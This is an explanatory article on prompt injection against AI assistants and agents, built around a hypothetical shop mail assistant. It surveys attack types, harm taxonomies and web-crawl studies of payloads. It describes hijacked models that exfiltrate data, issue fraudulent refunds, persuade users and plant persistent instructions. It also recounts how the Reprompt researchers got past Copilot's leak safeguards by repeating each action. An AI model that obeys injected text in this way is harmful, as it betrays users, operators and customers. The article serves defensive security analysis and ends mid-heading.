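# Harm from prompt injection when the attacker's goal is unknown

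## What is prompt injection, and which applications can it damage?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. An attacker writes text that the software passes to the model with the rest of its input, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker's text is usually called the payload. The attack works by the same mechanism whether the payload is a request for a joke or for a company's customer list.

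The software in question is an integrated application, which connects a language model to data, tools or other systems. A tool is a function the model can call to act outside the conversation, for example to send email or run code. If the model chooses a series of tool calls to complete a task, the application is an agent.

A hypothetical shop uses an AI assistant to read and handle its incoming mail. The assistant can look up 20,000 customer records, write to any address, and, without anyone's approval, grant up to 500 refunds a day of up to £200 each. Each power has an obvious business reason, and an owner who watched the assistant for a week would probably be pleased with it.

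### How instructions and data end up in one text

When mail arrives, the application assembles a single text for the model. The text starts with the developer's instructions (the system prompt), such as to answer politely and follow the refund policy, along with a list of available tools. A request from the shop's staff may come next, such as to clear the morning's inbox. The mail itself, which a stranger wrote, follows. If the model responds with a tool call, for example to look up the sender's record, the application runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model.

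*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents in general. It sorts the inputs by how much a designer should trust them. Prompts from the developer and the user are trusted, tool results are untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data are somewhere in between. But all the inputs that arrive while the agent is running go into a single context, where only textual separators divide them.

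Older software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a program that looks up a username in a database can send the command and the username separately, so the database engine never runs the username as a command. A language model instead receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them, whoever wrote them.

Developers label text as system, user or tool output, and train models to give the labels different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these labels affect the model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activations. Because the words never changed, the classifier could only learn how the labels changed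 the activations. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's.

The style of a passage leaves the same trace inside the model as its label does, and when the two conflict, the trace follows the style. The gardening example comes from one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also link this pattern to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

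The weakness shows even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) asked a model in a simulated email client only to summarise some emails. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the reader to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one. A person would have seen at once that the request was meant for the inbox's owner.

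Zverev and colleagues also proposed a measure. Treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short request unrelated to the task. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

where *p* is the distribution that supplies the triples and 𝒟 measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are. The first term puts the probe among the data, the second among the instructions. A model that simply glues its two inputs together produces identical outputs in both cases and scores zero.

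Nobody can compute that expectation directly, so the team built a test set of 9,160 items with giveaway words. In one item, the model must judge the sentiment of a business report, and an added question, the probe, asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score considers only items where the giveaway word appears when the probe is placed in the instructions. It is the share of those items where the word does not appear when the probe is placed in the data. No model in the 2024 tests scored high, and careful prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old and the result is mostly of historical interest, but the measure precisely defines the missing ability, which is to follow instructions without also following those that appear in the data.

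Some research tries to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. Ordinary models turn both into the same kind of internal vectors on entry. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the vectors for data so that the two differ from the start. This raises separation scores even without special safety training, but it is still a research design, and someone must decide beforehand which text is data.

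That decision is awkward for the mail assistant because customers write in to ask for things, and a rule to ignore every request in a mail would make the assistant useless. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, in which the agent may let what it reads determine what it does. They found that many defences look good on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside content, which doesn't help an application that has to act on that content.

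### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He based it on SQL injection, the classic database attack, because in both cases a program joins its own command to a stranger's text. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence into French but followed instructions in the sentence instead, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives an earlier date for the discovery, as the company had reported the flaw privately on 3 May. Within days of the naming, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Strangers publicly demonstrated the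 attack by getting the bot to recite its instructions and post a threat against the president.

Those are direct injections, in which the attacker types the payload into the application as a user would. In indirect prompt injection, a term that Kai Greshake and his team coined, the payload comes in through content the application fetches or receives, such as a web page, a file or an email. The user may have made an innocent request and may never see the injected text. Attacks on the mail assistant are indirect, although the attacker needs only the shop's address. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 deal with direct injection and 20 with indirect, and most of the work on agents deals with indirect injection.

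Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example to explain something its developer trained it to refuse. People often classify it as prompt injection, which Willison (2024) objects to. His test for prompt injection, recorded in the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. In a January 2024 note, he objected that NIST, the US standards agency, had counted jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, do much the same. A figure for "prompt injection" in one document may therefore include jailbreaks that another leaves out.

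Willison's distinction is the more useful one for thinking about harm. A jailbreak usually asks for something the model should refuse from anyone, while an injected request can be ordinary, such as forwarding an email or looking up an address. Zverev and colleagues argue that training a model to reject harmful prompts therefore misses the problem, which depends on where an instruction came from. The shop built its assistant to grant £150 refunds, but such a refund is a loss when the instruction came from someone with no right to it, and nothing in the refund itself shows the difference.

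### The target task and the injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. Call the model *f*. The user wants to accomplish a target task *t*, which consists of an instruction *s<sup>t</sup>* and data *x<sup>t</sup>*. The application joins the two and returns

$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

to the user, where ⊕ means putting one string after the other. The attacker cannot change the instruction or tamper with the model. The attacker can change the data, and so chooses an injected task *e*, with its own instruction *s<sup>e</sup>* and data *x<sup>e</sup>*, and uses some method 𝒜 to work it into the original:

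$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The attack succeeds if the application, now running *f*(*s<sup>t</sup>* ⊕ *x̃*), accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

Their running example is a hiring manager who uses an application to screen CVs. The target instruction is to say, with a yes or a no, whether the applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The data is the text of the CV. An applicant without the experience adds a command to print "yes", perhaps in white letters on a white background. The injected instruction is "print" and the injected data is "yes".

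The definition puts no condition on *e*. Liu and colleagues say the attacker may pick any task, whether or not it is related to the target task. They count this generality as a strength, and it does let the definition cover every known attack. It also makes the risk open-ended, because the definition identifies an injection without limiting the damage. Assessing the damage requires other facts, chiefly what the application can access and which tasks the model will carry out.

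A benchmark can't test every goal an attacker might have, because its injected tasks have to be fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues used seven tasks across ten models. The resulting attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected task) applies only to those tasks.

The injected task also differs from the attacker's goal, which is what the attacker hopes to gain or cause. In the CV example, the task is to print a word and the goal is presumably to get a job. The formalism has a symbol for the injected task but none for the attacker's goal.

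### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost.

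The compiler had permission to write in that directory, but the customer did not. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. That makes it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy adds that the debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. He doesn't record what the customer was after, but Tymshare lost its billing data whether the motive was fraud, curiosity or something else.

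Like the compiler, the mail assistant has authority that the people sending it requests lack, in this case the shop's authority over records and refunds. Hardy's solution for the compiler was to have each party hand it a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write there, so that the customer's request could only touch the customer's files. This requires a program that keeps track of which request came from whom, which a language model that reads everything as one text does unreliably. For this reason, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

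### Text back to the user, or tools within reach

The application in Liu and colleagues' model only returns an answer. Willison (2023) began *Prompt injection*, a post on the worst that could happen, with cases of this sort. In one, somebody tricks a translation service into talking like an eighteenth-century pirate. This does little harm because the person who sent the trick is also the one who gets the output. At worst, the sender extracts the developer's hidden prompt, which Willison thought developers should regard as public anyway.

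Willison worried about applications that can also call other services, run searches or execute code. Mail assistants were the clearest case. Justin Alvey had built a prototype for his phone that searched his mail and sent replies on spoken command, and Willison saw nothing to stop an incoming message from making such an assistant forward private mail to a stranger and then delete the traces. AI search was also vulnerable. Mark Riedl had put a line of invisible text on his academic profile page, and Bing started describing him as an expert on time travel. A manufacturer could use the same method to influence a product comparison.

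Willison also worried about ChatGPT's plugins, early add-ons that gave the chatbot access to outside data and services. He had written one that let it query a database. If a user also installed a mail plugin, an incoming message could trigger a database query and cause the answer to be sent out in a web link. Moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. When Willison asked ChatGPT to run a query and put the result in a link, it did. He was most troubled by how quickly the number of possible plugin combinations was growing.

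A chatbot without tools can also do harm. Greshake's team hid text in a web page that made Bing Chat try to get the user's real name and pass it on through a link while it kept answering the user. (Bing Chat did both tasks at once, so the "instead of" in Liu and colleagues' definition is a little too strict.) In a talk the following month, Willison raised the possibility of a page that makes a chat assistant encourage a vulnerable person to self-harm, which would require no tools.

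When an application only produces text, prompt injection usually does damage only if a person believes the answer or clicks the link. An application with tools can do damage without that step. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from harmful output to harmful action, and lists file access, credential retrieval, code execution and financial operations among the things an agent may do before a human reviewer steps in. The industry has moved far toward such agents since 2023 without fixing the underlying flaw. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, with an agent that can act on the user's behalf, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He wrote that attackers' objectives could range from influencing the agent's opinion while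 it shops to stealing private data and credentials.

The damage an attacker can do by hijacking the shop's mail assistant grows with each power the assistant has. If it can only draft a reply to whoever wrote in, the attacker gets a strange email, which might embarrass the shop. If it can also look up customer records, the attacker can ask for other people's. Once it can write to any address, the attacker can have those records sent anywhere and send every customer a convincing message in the shop's name. The refund tool adds losses of up to £100,000 a day, at 500 refunds of £200. Together these make up the assistant's reachable harm, which is all the damage someone could do with the data and tools open to it after a hijack. The shop could list much of this harm before any attack occurs.

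## How does the harm change with the attacker's goal?

Suppose a hostile email reaches the shop's mail assistant, and the model follows whatever instructions it contains. The entry point, model and tools stay the same while the attacker's goal varies. The staff member who told the assistant to clear the inbox is the user, the shop is the operator, and customers and suppliers are third parties.

### One email, seven goals

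| Attacker's goal | Loss | Who bears it | When it shows | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsense output | A usable summary and some staff time | User | At once | Yes, by reading the mail by hand |
| Biased answer | A sound decision | Operator, and anyone the bias hurts | Perhaps never | The answer, yes; a decision based on it, often not |
| Data theft | Control over customers' details | Customers, then the operator | Often weeks later, and from outside | No |
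| Refund fraud | Money | Operator | When somebody checks the accounts | Partly, if the bank acts in time |
| Deletion | Mail or records | Operator, and customers waiting for a reply | When somebody looks for them | Only from a backup |
| Running up costs | Money and computing time | Operator | At the next bill or usage alert | No, but the loss ends when the job stops |
| Foothold for later | Nothing at first | Anyone, later | When the attacker uses it | Only by finding every copy |

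The harm from a biased answer is easy to underestimate because the answer can look normal. For example, a supplier could use prompt injection to make a shop's AI assistant omit a competitor's cheaper offer from its summary. The shop would overpay, and the competitor would lose an order without learning why.

Data theft is just as hard to notice, because copying a record leaves the original where it was. The main trace is a message in the sent-mail folder, and staff who let an assistant handle their mail have little reason to look there. By the time customers start getting convincing scam messages, nobody can retrieve the copies. With refund fraud, the losses grow each day the attack goes unnoticed, because the assistant keeps issuing refunds.

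An attacker may want to delete more than the assistant's tools allow. The assistant has no tool for deleting customer records, so an email telling it to wipe the customer database achieves nothing. For convenience, the shop might later let it delete messages it has dealt with, and a similar email could then empty the inbox. Staff would notice that within minutes, but they might not notice a single deleted complaint until the customer phoned.

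An attacker who wants a foothold asks the assistant to keep the instruction somewhere it will read again, without asking for anything harmful yet. The shop's assistant has no long-term memory, but it can send email to any address, including the shop's own. It could therefore email the instruction to itself, and deleting the first email would not remove the copy. The attacker also gains time to see what the assistant can access before choosing what to take.

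### Greshake's six threats

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, who named indirect prompt injection, published the first classification of these harms in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They adapted categories from ordinary computer security into six threats: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. They sorted by threat rather than technique so that the scheme would still apply once techniques and models had changed. They also built demonstrations on Bing Chat and on mock applications with tools for search, email, an address book and memory.

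Information gathering covers the theft of credentials, personal details and conversations. One example is the Bing Chat test that tried to get the user's real name. Its scenario was a government trying to identify journalists who work on sensitive subjects, which could put someone in danger. In one session the tester mentioned being a journalist, and the chatbot asked whether they wrote under a pen name. The injected instructions were only to persuade the user without raising suspicion, so the model worked out this method itself.

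Similarly, in the fraud demonstration, the injected text told Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. The chatbot added, unprompted, that the offer would soon expire. This kind of fraud requires the model to persuade a person. With the shop's refund tool, there is no person to persuade, so refund fraud fits better under intrusion, which covers attackers who gain access to a system through the model and make it call other software.

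Intrusion also includes gaining a foothold in a system. In one test, a mock application stored part of the injected text in its memory. After Greshake and colleagues reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, and then it followed the injected instruction again. In another test, an application they had already compromised fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server. The visible effect in both tests was harmless, since the model only talked like a pirate, but the risk can't be judged from that effect because the injected text could have contained any other instruction.

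The team's malware category includes links to harmful downloads and injections that spread. A mock email assistant read a message containing a payload, looked up the user's contacts and sent the payload to them. At the shop, an attack on one inbox could reach up to 20,000 customers, some of whom may have assistants of their own, and the shop would probably learn of the attack from its customers.

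Manipulated content covers attacks that make an assistant give false or biased answers. The researchers got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, to avoid the *New York Times* as a source, and to tailor its answers to a conservative or a liberal reader. When they asked why the newspaper shouldn't be trusted, Bing Chat searched for supporting evidence and cited an article about the paper losing its verification mark on Twitter, which had nothing to do with accuracy. Availability covers attacks that make an assistant useless, block one of its functions or slow it down with a long background task. Attacks that run up costs are most like those that start long background tasks.

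These demonstrations used 2023 systems and, in many cases, prepared content. An attack on a code-completion tool worked in a small example but much less well inside a larger program. The demonstrations show that each kind of harm is possible, as intended, but they include no success rates, so they don't show how often to expect it.

### NIST's objectives

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI classifies them by which property of the system the attacker wants to break. Cisco, whose researchers co-wrote the 2025 edition, says the previous edition focused on predictive AI (models that make predictions from past data) and grouped attacks under three objectives. Vassilev, the lead author, defined these in a conference presentation as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model (availability breakdown), causing incorrect output (integrity violation), and learning about the training data (privacy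 compromise).

The new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) applies the three objectives to generative AI as well and adds a fourth, misuse enablement, which means getting around the limits an owner has set on how people may use a system. This mostly describes jailbreaking, which an attacker who emails the mail assistant hardly needs.

The older definition of privacy is too narrow for an integrated application. The shop's customer records are in a database that the assistant can query, not in its model's training data, so the privacy objective has to cover whatever the application can look up.

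If attacks are classified by the security property they violate, data theft is a privacy compromise, and nonsense output, deletion and running up costs are mostly attacks on availability. A biased summary and fraudulent refunds are both integrity violations, because in each case the assistant does its job wrongly in the attacker's favour. This classification helps an engineer see which property needs protecting. It is much less useful to a shop owner, because it groups refunds, which the owner would find in the accounts, with a biased summary, which the owner might never discover. A foothold is even harder to classify, because its objective depends on what the attacker does with it later.

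### Unit 42's severity levels

Unlike the two classifications, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) ranks the harms, for injections on web pages. Unit 42 is the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Low severity covers disrupting an AI system's work without lasting harm, and medium covers biasing its output where no money is involved. High covers direct financial gain or getting scams and phishing through, and critical covers attacks on infrastructure, on the model's core integrity or on privacy at large scale. The last column below applies each level to the shop.

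| Level | Unit 42's examples | Similar requests to the mail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Irrelevant output, harmless resistance to scraping, minor waste of computing | A spoiled summary or a larger bill |
| Medium | Manipulated hiring or reviews, making an assistant refuse a page | A wrong picture of a supplier or a complaint |
| High | Getting scams past content checks, promoting phishing sites, unauthorised payments | Fraudulent refunds |
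| Critical | Destroying data, leaking sensitive data or the system prompt, crashing the host | Stolen records; an order to delete the database fails |

Unit 42 grades injections by the attacker's intent because defenders have little information about which payload techniques succeed. A grade therefore describes the harm that would follow if the injection worked. For example, Unit 42 gives a critical grade to a hidden line on a web page that tells an AI system to delete its database. It notes that an agent with the necessary privileges could cause data loss if it obeyed, but the grade would be the same if every agent that read the page could only write summaries.

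The ranking can overstate some harms and understate others. It rates a leaked system prompt as critical, although Willison advised treating system prompts as public from the start. It rates manipulated hiring as medium, although a better-qualified applicant can lose the job because of it and will probably never find out.

It is also hard to infer intent from a payload. Someone who writes "delete your database" on a personal website may want to destroy data, annoy a scraping company or amuse their friends. Unit 42 describes another page it rated critical as an attempt to block data extraction, but the page also contains commands to erase a file system and crash the machine. Unit 42's definition of low severity includes protective intent, so the page could have been rated low for its author's purpose, but Unit 42 rated it critical because of its commands. In practice, the scale grades the injected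 task, and readers still have to guess the attacker's goal.

This is a reasonable choice for Unit 42's purpose, because a company that filters web pages for many customers can't know which agent will open a page next and has to allow for a powerful one. But it would be a mistake to read a count of critical payloads as a count of serious incidents. The shop knows exactly what tools its assistant has, so it can drop database deletion from the list, keep the theft of records at the top, and revise both when it adds a tool.

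The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection has a rating of high. The page, which the team reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Its author hid the text in several ways and labelled some of the layers in the code. If the attempts had worked, the buyers would have borne most of the loss, while the company running the ad reviewer would only have looked careless. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use.

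### What surveys of live web pages found

The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines.

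This produced 31,206 matches, many of them tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly by grouping similar ones, and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About one in 124,000 URLs in the Common Crawl part contained an injection.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 |
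| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Exfiltration | 13 | 10 |

An injection could have several labels, so the rows add up to 20,249, about a third more than the number of injections. Almost all the disruptive injections are requests for garbage, such as random numbers or endless repetition. Only 157 contain commands of the kind that delete files or database tables. Data protection means telling AI systems not to collect or reuse personal information or copyrighted work. Bot identification usually means asking any AI reader to include a particular word in its answer, so that the person who receives the answer, for example as a job application, can tell that an AI wrote it.

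Many of these payloads were meant as defence. In the Common Crawl part, site operators themselves inserted 80.6% of the injections. Any harm would fall mostly on companies that scrape the web, through spoiled data and wasted computing. The reputation group looks more like a conventional attack. It includes 1,040 attempts to promote content or products and 48 to promote a job candidate. One of those 48 was meant to get its author a perfect score and take five points off everyone else's.

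In the 13 exfiltration attempts, attackers sought either the system prompt or secrets such as passwords and access keys. Khodayari and colleagues found that these attempts and the destructive commands mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems. The shop's assistant is a customer-support agent, so the rarest label in the survey is the most relevant to the shop.

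To test whether models would comply, the team then asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the raw server response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The team checked all 5,200 runs by hand and found that the models followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

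Models complied most often with injections in plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for HTML and for snapshots and 0.2% for raw responses. A likely explanation is that the code shows when a passage has been hidden, and removing the code makes the passage look like ordinary text. The smallest models complied most often, at 8% on plain text. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, complied in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

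These low rates need careful interpretation because around a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones ended in an error, mostly when the page was too long for the model, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an injection. The test also ended at the summary, so Khodayari and colleagues did not measure whether a model that follows a web page's instruction to switch to German would also follow one to send an email. The payloads often persist. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

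Unit 42's telemetry, collected through its parent company's security work, shows a different mix of attacker goals from the survey above. The most common goal was producing irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) also used Common Crawl. The team searched several monthly editions for well-known phrases, used Gemini to classify the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to drive AI readers away, and small numbers of payloads for exfiltration or destruction. One deterrent sent AI readers to a page that never stops loading. Some site owners intended no harm and used prompt injection only to get useful context into AI summaries.

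Google judged most of the payloads unsophisticated, and many appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It also reported that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could come from a modest number of pages.

In the same month, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), written for the security company Forcepoint, described ten cases. Two are meant to obtain money, one through a $5,000 PayPal transfer and the other through a donation link. One is meant to obtain an access key, one to delete what looks like a backup directory, and one to send the agent to a website's administration page. Two are meant to stop the AI from answering. Of the other three, one redirects visitors, one advertises the site's author, and one is possibly a test of which systems are vulnerable.

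Sewani also points out that the same payload has a greater impact when the agent has more privileges, a factor Unit 42's scale leaves out.

### Why the shares differ

The gap is widest for destruction, which makes up 14.2% of Unit 42's telemetry, while the destructive commands that Khodayari and colleagues counted make up about 1% of their injections. Some of this difference must come from sampling. A security company has reason to look hardest at suspicious sites, while Common Crawl covers a broad range of the public web. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages its percentages represent, and as Khodayari and colleagues point out, neither Unit 42 nor Google estimates how common injections are on the web as a whole.

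The two surveys also use different labels. For example, a site owner may try to keep AI scrapers away from personal profiles by telling them to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues could count this as both disruption and data protection. Unit 42 could count it as irrelevant output or as harmless resistance to scraping, depending on how much weight the analyst gives the owner's reason. Content moderation, Unit 42's third-largest group, has no separate label in Khodayari and colleagues' larger survey.

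How common each goal appears also depends on whether injections or hosts are counted. In the larger survey, one payload, an instruction to send the AI's user to another website, accounts for 1,262 injections, all on a single host. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. Counted by host, data protection becomes nearly as common as disruption, and bot identification becomes far less common than either. Even the host counts don't measure prevalence, since most of the hosts came from the targeted searches on Censys and Shodan.

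Forcepoint's ten cases can't show what share of attacks has each goal, because Sewani picked them as examples. One of them, the site with the $5,000 payment request, also appears in Unit 42's report, so adding the two reports' cases together would count it twice.

Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all began by searching for familiar English phrases. This finds people who copy those phrases but tends to miss anyone who encodes the payload, writes it in another language or words it as ordinary business text. Google may well be right that sophistication is low, but its search method favoured that result.

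The surveys also disagree on whether anyone is organising these attacks. Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their injections, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a popular joke would also produce repeated wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

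### What public pages leave out

An attacker who puts a payload on a public web page doesn't know which AI systems will read it or what they can do, so the attacker has reason to request something any model can carry out, such as printing nonsense or praising a product. Someone who emails the shop knows who will receive the message and can guess that the assistant handles refunds. They can word the request as a normal complaint, read the reply and try again. Greshake and colleagues distinguished payloads that a system retrieves from payloads that an attacker sends, such as by email.

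Researchers can also count only the attacks they can see. Google notes that its scan misses most social media because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues add that customer-support agents often work in private and restricted services, and that a hostile website could show its payload only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else. None of these surveys cover email, shared documents, support tickets or internal chat. An attacker with a working method has good reason to keep it in those private channels, since defenders can easily find and block a payload on a public page.

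The 13 exfiltration attempts are therefore weak evidence about the risk of data theft from the shop. They suggest that few people publish such payloads on the open web in a form a phrase search can catch. The number of people who send them to businesses could be much larger or close to zero, and the web surveys don't measure it.

Laboratory work on email fills only part of the gap. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) describes a Forcepoint test in which researchers set the criteria for success in advance, hid a payload in the HTML of an email, and fed it to a summariser with no defences. The attack worked every time. But the researchers built both the email and the target, so the result shows that the attack is possible, not how many people use it. Counting them would require access to private inboxes, which no public crawl has.

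## Why can the goal stay unknown after an injection is found?

Researchers with access to private inboxes could count hostile emails, but they would not always learn what the senders wanted. Someone can have the whole payload, or a full log of what the application did, and still be unable to identify the attacker's goal. How much they can infer depends on their evidence, which differs greatly between developers, people who find payloads and people who clean up after attacks.

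### What the designer, the analyst and the responder can see

A designer works before any attack has happened. Whoever set up the shop's mail assistant knows its tools, the data they open and the limits on each, but has no payload or attacker to study. The designer can learn from news of a particular weakness how an attacker might get in, but not what the attacker will try to do. In January 2026, the security news site The Hacker News described a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. An attacker could exploit it to use up a victim's computing quota, call tools without the user noticing, plant lasting instructions or steal data.

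An analyst often finds a payload before any application has followed its instructions. The evidence is the payload's wording, where it turned up, how its author hid it, who owns the page or mail account, and any copies elsewhere. Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues were mostly in this position. The analyst usually has to guess which application the payload's author was targeting.

When an application has done something odd, the responder starts with a log of tool calls, the sent messages, the changed records and perhaps the model's written reasoning. If the application kept everything the model read, the responder may find the payload too. Otherwise, the payload may be lost because the web page has changed or someone has deleted the email. The shop's responder might see that the assistant looked up 300 customer records on Tuesday night and have no idea why.

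In a small business, one person may do all three jobs, but better evidence for one job often doesn't help with the others. For example, more detailed logs help the responder but not the designer, who can't log an attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Payloads too generic to interpret

Khodayari and colleagues tried to infer the purposes of injections from their wording. They converted each injection into a vector that represents its meaning, then used an algorithm to group injections with similar meanings. Two researchers independently reviewed the groups and assigned one or more labels to each. They based the labels on the injections because a ready-made list might have missed purposes specific to web pages.

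Of the 15,387 injections, 2,632 (about 17%) fell into a class called Generic Content Override. These payloads are clearly meant to replace the model's task with another one, but the reviewers could not reliably tell what the attacker hoped to get from it.

About 64% of the payloads in this class pressure the model by claiming authority, 61% use jailbreak language, and 56% dictate the form of the output. Whoever wrote them put effort into making a model comply, or copied someone who had, but gave no hint of the reason. The likely target doesn't reveal the goal either. This is the only class in the survey aimed at all five kinds of agent that the researchers distinguished: scrapers, search systems, customer-support agents, hiring tools and general-purpose agents. The class is also concentrated on 121 hosts, so the habits of a few site owners may explain much of it.

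One of the most common templates in the survey is a request for a story on a topic that changes from page to page. It accounts for 1,463 injections on just two hosts. The request would look the same whether the author wanted to spoil scraped data or find out if AI systems were reading the site.

The 17% is probably a low estimate of how often the goal is unclear, because the labels on the other injections describe only the objective that the text expresses. When two reviewers agree on a label, they have read the text the same way, which is useful for counting but doesn't confirm what the attacker wanted.

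### When the real orders arrive later

Sometimes a payload is readable but doesn't yet contain the instructions that would reveal the attacker's goal. *Reprompt* documents an attack of this kind, which researchers at the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026. It targeted Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, and the victim only had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link.

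The attack exploited a feature that let a link to Copilot include a question, which Copilot would treat as if the user had typed it. An attacker could replace the question with an instruction and email the link to the victim. That instruction told Copilot to contact the attacker's server, carry out the commands in the reply, send back the result and wait for the next command. Copilot's safeguards against leaking data covered only the initial request, and the researchers got past them by having Copilot perform each action twice. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the chat.

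An analyst who inspected the link would therefore find an instruction to follow further instructions. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that, in their demonstration, the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. They could have used the same link to ask which files the user had opened that day, or about their holiday plans. Varonis points out that nobody can tell from the starting prompt which data the attacker is taking.

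The attacker can also base each request on the previous answer. If an answer reveals the victim's industry, the next request can seek more sensitive details about the victim's work. Such an attacker may have no definite goal when the victim clicks, beyond seeing what is there. In that case, even a perfect reading of the first prompt could not reveal the goal, because the attacker hasn't chosen one yet.

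Greshake's team showed in 2023 that a hijacked mock application could fetch new instructions from a server, and Reprompt later did the same in a commercial product. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the method doesn't depend on that link. The shop's assistant can't open web pages, so an attacker might instead send an email that asks it to obey any later message with a certain order number. That email would contain no request for records or money, so staff who found it would have to wait for a later message to learn more about the attacker's goal.

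Unlike a record of the whole exchange, the link alone doesn't show what left the system. An analyst who contacts the server afterwards may find that the attacker has shut it down or set it to return something harmless.

### Payloads that wait for a condition

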